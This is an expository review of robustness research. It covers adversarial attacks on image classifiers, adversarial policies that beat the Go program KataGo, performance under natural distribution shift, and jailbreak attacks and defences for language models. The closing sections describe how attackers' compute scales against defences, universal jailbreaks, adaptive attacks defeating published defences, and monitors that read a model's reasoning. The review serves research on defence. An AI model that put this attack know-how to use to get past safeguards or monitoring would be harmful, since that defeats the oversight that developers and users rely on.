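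AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes two as versions of PGD that check their progress. A third looks for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradients. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The settings are fixed, so a defender can't make a network look better by choosing weak ones. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended models and often found that the published robustness was over 10 percentage points too high.

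Croce, Hein and others then built RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their AutoAttack scores. It excludes some kinds of defence that mainly disable gradient-based attacks. Researchers could still tune a defence to resist AutoAttack in particular, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and records each defence's lowest accuracy under any known attack. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

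### Progress on CIFAR-10

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 44% as the starting point for progress on CIFAR-10, a little below what Mądry's team had measured with its own attacks. By 2021 the figure was about 66%, according to *Adversarial Robustness*, CodeSOTA's page of benchmark results. Peng and colleagues reached 71% in 2023 with the help of 50 million artificial training images, as a copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query* shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to almost 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed a 2024 model by Amini and colleagues as the most robust, at just over 75%.

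| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry | 87.3% | 44% |
| 2023 | Peng | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Amini | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The robustness gap shrank from about 43 percentage points to about 18, while clean accuracy rose. This is substantial progress, but it has slowed, from a gain in robust accuracy of about 7 points a year between 2018 and 2021 to about 3 points a year between 2021 and 2024. The best model still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 3% of its range.

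Robust models also remain less accurate on ordinary images. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right, almost 6 percentage points more than Amini's model. Part of the difference comes from comparing networks of different designs, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. The 41 CIFAR-10 models for which he had an exact match were on average about 8 points less accurate. The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the ten most robust models were on average 21 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet they were 13 points less accurate, although the attacker there could change each pixel value by only 4 steps.

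### What more computing power can achieve

Ordinary image classifiers improve predictably with more computing power. Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether robust ones do too. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the number of attack steps, the loss function and the use of artificial images. They then fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computation:

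Robust accuracy = 50.86 × C^0.01

C is the amount of computation used in training. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02, so a network at 60% would rise to a little over 61%.

The curve poorly predicts what researchers can achieve by other means. Taken literally, it implies that going from 60% to 71% would need millions of times more computation, yet Peng's team had already reached 71%. Peng's team used 50 million artificial images, while Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million. Debenedetti's team also had difficulty reproducing earlier work. They got 59.92% with a training recipe whose published score was 63.58%, and careful checks of their code didn't explain the difference.

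Bartoldson and colleagues treated the amount and quality of training data as separate variables. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, which came from generators of varying quality. For images as good as real ones, their formula for the loss is:

Loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. The fitted curves showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million.

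The same curves suggest that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the paper's own best model. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and it applies only to current methods. Amini's model, a network of the same basic design and size, later gained another 1.6 points.

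To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Three people labelled these images and got about 64% right on average. If people labelled all of the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost the same as the projected ceiling. The three labellers scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attacks had made the images harder for them too.

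The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In some, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so changes that would hardly matter in a normal photograph can alter what a person sees. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%, and people's was an estimated 96.46%.

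This comparison is rough because all three people belonged to the research team and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people. It does make the 90% ceiling less discouraging, since a classifier that agreed with people would also be marked wrong on the invalid images. But a 17-point gap remains after correcting for those images, and nobody has found a practical way to close it.

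Extra computation can also help after training, when a model produces its answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this with models that take both images and text. The extra computation made models considerably more resistant to attack if training had already given them some ability to keep following their security instructions on attacked inputs. It did not always increase resistance, even when it improved ordinary performance. Most of the models were small, so it's unclear how well this would work for the largest ones.

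### Attacks outside the training range

The CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained held up against pixel changes no larger than those used in training. Accuracy fell when the changes were larger, and for MNIST it dropped sharply soon after they exceeded the size used in training.

Defences also generalise poorly to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging option for each image, the models did worse than random guessing. This standard is harsh because it includes the strongest version of every attack, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limits a defender chose for training. *Auto-ART* also cites a proposal to judge defences by how well they adapt as new attacks appear, which may be more realistic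 than expecting one round of training to cover every attack.

### The attack on KataGo

Image classifiers are not clearly better than people at their task, so their weaknesses might reflect limited ability. Go can test that explanation. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

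KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. It learned mostly by playing against itself, using as much computation as one V100 graphics processor could do in more than 15,000 days. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

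There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be robust. It had trained against an opponent that was trying to win, and an idealised version of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. An ordinary self-play program searches ahead by using its own network to predict both players' moves. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves. A beginner would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers started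 the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass when passing ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. These wins were arguably a technicality, because they relied on a computer scoring rule that counts stones most human players would agree to remove. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

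The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. A human player can easily spot the danger, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

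This "cyclic" adversary trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and searched only 600 positions per move. It won most games even when KataGo searched far more:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is imprecise, since a result from 50 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%. Search clearly helps KataGo defend against the attack, but searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

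The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single scale of playing strength can't describe these results, so KataGo's record against strong opponents didn't predict how it would do against the adversary.

The adversary transferred poorly to programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it relies on predictions of KataGo's moves, which are often wrong for other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make winning impossible. Other people have used the same approach to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo,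 FineArt and Sai, so the underlying weakness transferred much better than the adversary did.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from cyclic positions. This worked against the original adversary, which later lost all 50 games to an updated network that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it used a slightly different version of the same trick to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

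Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's continuing programme, which by then included more than twice as much training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that a network focused on local patterns might have trouble recognising a large ring.

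Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's network, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's network, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences still made attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary's win rate against Wu's December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to any adversary it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

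Most of the new attacks still used rings but changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations no harder to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule. One adversary found an unrelated weakness in Wu's December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but was less effective against deeper search.

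The transformer result is strong evidence that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. The new program played at about the level of top professionals when it searched 32,768 positions, and it won two of three games against professionals. Yet it still lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo and can't beat a competent amateur.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers did better in a more limited test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two types of layer and started games from 24 positions that already contained rings. The original adversary won 24% of 720 games against the mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, a step that had defeated each of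 the earlier defences.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding it. Over the nine rounds of training, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. A program might therefore become robust if researchers could find enough different attacks with little computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which a game-playing system performs badly, without training an adversary. Nobody has yet shown that training on a collection of such situations would make KataGo safe from a new adversary.

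### Whether the Go results apply elsewhere

KataGo is a clear counterexample to the claim that superhuman average performance is enough for robustness. It is less clear how much we can infer from it about systems that do many kinds of work, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

On one view, the Go programs failed because their training was narrow, and broader training would prevent many similar failures. KataGo learned mainly from its own games, in which neither side had much reason to build large rings, so the network rarely had to evaluate them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness now that they have ruled out the convolutional design. A language model learns from text by millions of people, which covers far more unusual situations.

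The experiment by Ju and colleagues casts some doubt on this explanation. They trained their full-size Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly. That network was fairly small and much weaker than KataGo, so the comparison is imperfect. Strong human players also rarely build such rings, which suggests that networks misjudge situations that are rare in their training games, whatever the source of those games. More varied training data would leave fewer such situations, but an attacker can search for the ones that remain.

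Adversaries have also beaten systems other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues describe work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an adversary against a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapted. The adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions. Earlier researchers had beaten simulated robots in a similar way, though those robots were less capable than people. All these systems learned through self-play, so we can't tell from them whether other training methods would do better. Programs for poker and Stratego use methods that aim more directly at strategies no opponent can exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying these methods in Go.

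Robustness should in several respects be easier to achieve in Go than in most real work. The attacker can choose only from the legal moves, and winning and losing are unambiguous. The purpose of the game is to play well against an attacker, so there is no basic conflict between clean and robust accuracy. *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research group FAR.AI about the three defences, concludes that robustness is likely to be even harder to achieve in more complex settings.

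That conclusion depends on which difference matters more. If the main obstacle is the number of moves open to an attacker, general systems will be harder to protect than KataGo. If it is the narrow range of games that self-play produces, they may be easier to protect, at least against attacks that resemble something in their training data. The Go experiments can't settle this, because nobody has trained an equally strong Go program on much more varied games and then searched for new attacks on it.

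The attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a program that never learned from its losses. A company that runs a system on its own servers can limit these advantages by restricting access, looking for repeated failures and updating the system after an attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind, which keep learning while an attacker is practising. Such defences would offer less protection once a weakness became widely known, since Pelrine needed only records of past games to learn a strategy that worked against several other programs.

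## Performance when conditions differ from training

The evidence on natural shifts, meaning changes in conditions that nobody designed to make a system fail, is more encouraging than the evidence on attacks. Systems that do better in ordinary tests usually also do better in new conditions, and training on more varied data has reduced the remaining drop in performance.

### How researchers test for natural shifts

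One mild test is to rebuild a familiar test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, from about the same years, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, than on the original, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one scored 82.9% on the original set and 72.2% on the new one.

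Chance can't explain the drop, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point. The drop also doesn't seem to come from the years developers spent tuning classifiers against the original test images. That tuning should have inflated the newest classifiers' scores the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their old level. People do about equally well on both sets, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, so the extra difficulty seems to be specific to the classifiers.

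Larger shifts come from practical uses of machine learning. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets and split most of them by source, so that a model trains on some hospitals, regions or software projects and faces others in the test. These are four of their results for ordinary training:

| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
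| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Region | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing Python code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Flagging toxic comments | From the average to the worst-served demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

A drop like this can mislead if the new conditions are also harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second wheat model that had seen some images from the new region, and compared both models on the same test. The second model scored about 14 points higher, a difference due to unfamiliarity alone.

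WILDS shows how much natural shifts can reduce performance, but not how much they usually do, because Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that caused a large drop. They left out several that did not, including shifts between product reviews from different years and categories, and between road scenes from different places.

Researchers can also corrupt existing images with noise, blur or artificial fog. This lets them control the shift precisely, but the results are poor predictors of how models handle natural shifts. Among the models Taori and colleagues examined, robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2.

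### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted accuracy under various shifts against ordinary accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. R² (1 means that the line explains all the variation) was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. More training data of the same kind, longer training or a different network design moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

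The line is straightest when both axes use the function Φ⁻¹ from randomised smoothing, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For ImageNetV2 an ordinary straight line also works well over the range that Recht and colleagues tested:

New accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A classifier that scores 80% on the original test should score 68.6% on the new one, and a classifier that scores 90% should score 79.7%. A 10-point improvement on the original test therefore corresponds to an improvement of about 11 points on the new one. The more accurate classifier still loses 10.3 points on the new test, compared with 11.4 for the less accurate one.

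Some shifts don't follow the pattern. In the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the line can even slope downwards, with the best ordinary scores going to the models that do worst under shift, when mislabelled training data is combined with many irrelevant features.

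Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy in new conditions without labelled examples from them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they fail when groups within the data carry strong misleading cues. The pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals had a cue of this kind, so these methods are unreliable in the kind of case where a hospital would most need a warning.

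### Effective robustness

Since accuracy alone predicts so much, Taori and colleagues proposed measuring a model against the line. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has beyond what the line predicts:

Effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the ordinary score

If a model scores 80% on the original ImageNet test, the line predicts that it will score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 75% instead, its effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. A more accurate model that scores 90% on the original test has a predicted score of 79.7%, so if it scores 76%, its effective robustness is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points. Real classifiers are rarely this far from the line. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the original test and 67.0% on the new one, where the line predicts 66.7%.

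The more accurate model in this example still gets more of the new images right, so effective robustness alone doesn't make a method worth using. Taori and colleagues also ask whether adding the method to a model raises that model's accuracy under distribution shift.

By these standards, most attempts to make image classifiers robust failed on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with a feature meant to increase robustness. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several shifts, and even that did not always help. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5, but one model trained on 300 million images ended up slightly below the trend line for standard models.

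### What special training methods gained

Another family of methods tries to find features that work across different sources of data. The developer labels each training example by source, such as photographs, cartoons or sketches, and the method penalises features that behave differently across sources. Many papers reported gains over plain training, which minimises the average error across all the examples.

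Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) checked these gains with DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections, each from several sources. They hid one source at a time, trained on the others, and gave every method the same networks and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. After 45,900 training runs, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden sources, and the averages for eight special methods ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Other ways of choosing the settings changed the scores, but no method beat plain training by more than one point. Much of the earlier advantage probably came from comparing new methods with a weak version of plain training.

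Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS, with one large exception: a method that gives more weight to the groups with the highest error raised accuracy on toxic comments from 56% to 70% for the worst-served group. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that the record is mixed because special methods work when the misleading cue is simple and changes a lot, like the colour of a digit, and work less well when the shift is subtle and spread over many features. Even with coloured digits, the advantage shrinks with more data. With 500 training examples, the best special method scored 74.5% and plain training 69.0%; with 2,000, they scored 91.5% and 90.0%.

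These results count against the view that robustness to natural shifts needs its own training methods, but not against efforts to collect better data.

### CLIP and the variety of its data

CLIP, a model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), departed furthest from the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift. It learned to match about 400 million internet images with their accompanying text. It classifies a photograph by comparing the image with a short description of each possible label, so it needs no training on ImageNet. On seven natural shifts, CLIP reduced the gap between the two accuracies by up to 75%.

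OpenAI's researchers then fitted CLIP's final step to the ImageNet training data. Ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. Higher ordinary accuracy is therefore a good sign of robustness only when the models being compared learned from similar data.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) changed these one at a time and found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the mix of images in its training data, not from the size of the training set, the use of language or the training objective. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test images, and performance hardly changed, so copies of test images in the training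 data do not explain this robustness either.

That left a more basic objection. Perhaps wide training data only makes the shift smaller, because the "new" conditions are no longer new, and the model is no better at coping with conditions it has never seen. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by removing a whole style of image instead of near-copies. They trained versions of CLIP on 57 million images each, with or without drawings, paintings and other renditions:

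| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The objection is largely right about these models. When the training data contained no renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them, and increasing the training set from 4 million images to 57 million left the relative loss about the same. OpenAI's researchers had seen a similar failure with handwritten digits, which were almost absent from their training data. Their CLIP model classified 88% of the digits correctly, less than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels.

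But training on photographs did help with renditions. A score of 17.8% is far above chance when there are hundreds of possible labels, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. Broad training seems to let a model learn an unfamiliar condition from fewer examples, even when it doesn't prepare the model to handle that condition without further training.

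### Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

Language models learn from so much text that researchers struggle to find problems unlike anything in it, so they invent artificial problems or choose very rare ones. Much of the dispute is about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. The first operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models were always right on combinations they had been trained on. Models trained on every pair of operations except applying the second operation twice got that pair right 0.01% of the time. They wrote the correct intermediate step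 and then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because models that know only two operations have had little chance to learn how to combine operations in general. They also usually adapted quickly with further training in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of the new kind. Zhao and colleagues report the general pattern in two existing models as well, but these have only 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their theorem, like the one by Ben-David and colleagues, sets only an upper limit on error when conditions differ from training.

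In other experiments, reasoning does carry over to problems that need more steps than those in training. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on problems that needed at most four steps solved problems that needed up to 11. This depends on the training data containing enough simple examples for the model to learn a step it can repeat.

Success in training doesn't guarantee success under new conditions. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to work backwards from a function's output to a possible input. On familiar functions, it used a sound and efficient strategy and got about 90% right, but it stopped using that strategy on new functions presented in the same format. The model had the ability and had not learned a trick to earn rewards, so the problem was that it failed to recognise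 when the strategy applied.

Testing a system without tools can make it look more fragile than it would be in practice, where it can use them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested models on logic circuits that had to be worked out one step at a time. As the circuits got deeper, the accuracy of both small and leading models collapsed when they worked alone, but not when they could write and run code.

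Some large gaps remain even when models get help. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, no model solved more than about 11%, even with documentation for each language. With a single attempt, the models solved only the easiest problems. Three worked examples added less than one point on average, and the best score came from letting a model run its program and correct it up to five times.

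This is striking evidence that skill in a familiar language doesn't transfer automatically, but it overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and a good human programmer would also be slow in them. Sharma and Chopra tested models from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do considerably better.

Together with the CLIP results, these tests make the objection about wider data more convincing as an explanation than as a forecast. A company that wants a system to read drawings can add drawings to the training data, often only a few. It doesn't matter to the company whether this made the shift smaller or the system more robust. The objection matters most for conditions that nobody can foresee or collect data on. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual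 prices, made those prices more extreme and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

### Why the trend need not extend to attacks

The view that robustness comes with capability is mostly correct for shifts that nobody chose. More capable models usually lose less performance under these shifts, and the broad training that makes them capable also covers more of the conditions they will meet. The same trend need not hold for deliberate attacks, and a simple model by Miller and colleagues helps explain why.

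Imagine two classes as two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a shift that moves the centre of each cloud by a distance b. In the simplest case:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (b/σ) × c

Here σ is the spread of each cloud along any one dimension, and c, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how closely the shift aligns with the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. If the shift is unrelated to the classifier, c is close to zero, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. In 10,000 dimensions, the magnitude of c is typically about 0.01.

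Suppose ordinary accuracy is 97.7%, which makes the first term 2, and suppose b/σ is 3. A random shift changes the total by about 0.03, and accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point. An attacker who knows the classifier can move the clouds equally far in the direction that makes c equal to −1. The total is then 2 − 3 = −1, and accuracy falls to 16%.

Tests on real classifiers also suggest that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between resistance to pixel attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Adversarial training made classifiers more consistent across neighbouring frames of a video, but in one of the two video tests they averaged 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same design. This mixed result gives at best partial support to Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that training against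 the worst case would also prepare systems for rare events. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP generally had no robustness advantage over standard models.

More capable image classifiers can do much better on a fixed set of difficult inputs. The ImageNet-A test set consists of ordinary photographs that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Weaker networks also got nearly all of them wrong, but among stronger networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. An attacker, however, isn't limited to a fixed set and can search for new failures in every new model.

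## Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. The effort needed to find one has risen sharply for some models and hardly at all for others, and work on defences seems to explain most of the difference. Larger models benefit more from that work, but size alone gives no reliable protection. Letting a model reason for longer helps against many attacks but not all.

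### Model size and defensive training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran automated attacks on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers made by retraining language models for tasks such as spotting spam or telling positive film reviews from negative ones. These tasks have clear right answers, so the researchers could count successful attacks exactly.

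Without defensive training, larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The benefit of size was clearer among chatbots whose developer had already trained them to refuse harmful requests.

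Adversarial training improved robustness much more than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a model, added 200 of the altered inputs to a growing pool, and retrained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary inputs. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or rose, so these classifiers showed little of the accuracy loss seen in image recognition.

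Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though they used more computing power in total. They also kept more of their robustness when the attack changed slightly. When the attack changed more, models of every size did badly, much as KataGo did against rings it hadn't trained on.

Attackers can also spend more, and their success rate rose smoothly with the computing power they used. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues worked out how much an attacker needs in order to succeed 2% of the time. Their trend lines have this form:

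Attack computation needed = c × (defence computation)^k

The attacker's costs grew in proportion to the defender's spending on adversarial training raised to the power k, and k was less than 1 for every model size studied. If k were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. The attacker therefore gains when both sides double their spending.

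Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continued, a sufficiently large model would take more compute to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation from fairly small classifiers, but it gives some support to the view that robustness will improve with scale, provided developers also train for it. The comparison leaves out one advantage for each side. A defender trains the model once, while these attackers had to spend compute on each input. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across a range of forbidden requests, can reuse it with almost no further compute.

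*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measures attack success against the computing power spent, using chatbots with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The benefit of size again depended on the kind of attack. The paper reports that safety got worse after two common late stages of training, so training that makes a model more useful can make it easier to misuse. In one stage, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the other, it is rewarded for solving problems with checkable solutions.

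Some rankings suggest that mid-sized models are the most secure, but the evidence is weak because the ranked models differ in age and safeguards as well as size. F5, which sells security products, ranks Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 first on its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a security score of 98. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is second with about 95, while the larger Claude Opus 5 is fifth with 93 and Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh. But F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) put Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, at the top for both security and capability.

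### Longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more robust. They gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more computing power for each answer, without adversarial training. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions.

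This is the best evidence that a general capability can bring robustness without special effort, since the extra reasoning was not aimed at any particular attack. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect that a request breaks its rules, but it can't make up for vague rules or rules the model was never trained to apply. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found a similar limit for models that take both images and text.

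Longer reasoning also makes every request slower and more expensive, though nearly all requests are harmless. But it lets companies run a monitor that reads the reasoning and may spot a harmful plan before the model writes its answer, even if the attacker has disguised the answer.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

Many published defences for language models have failed under adaptive attack, as early defences for image classifiers did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

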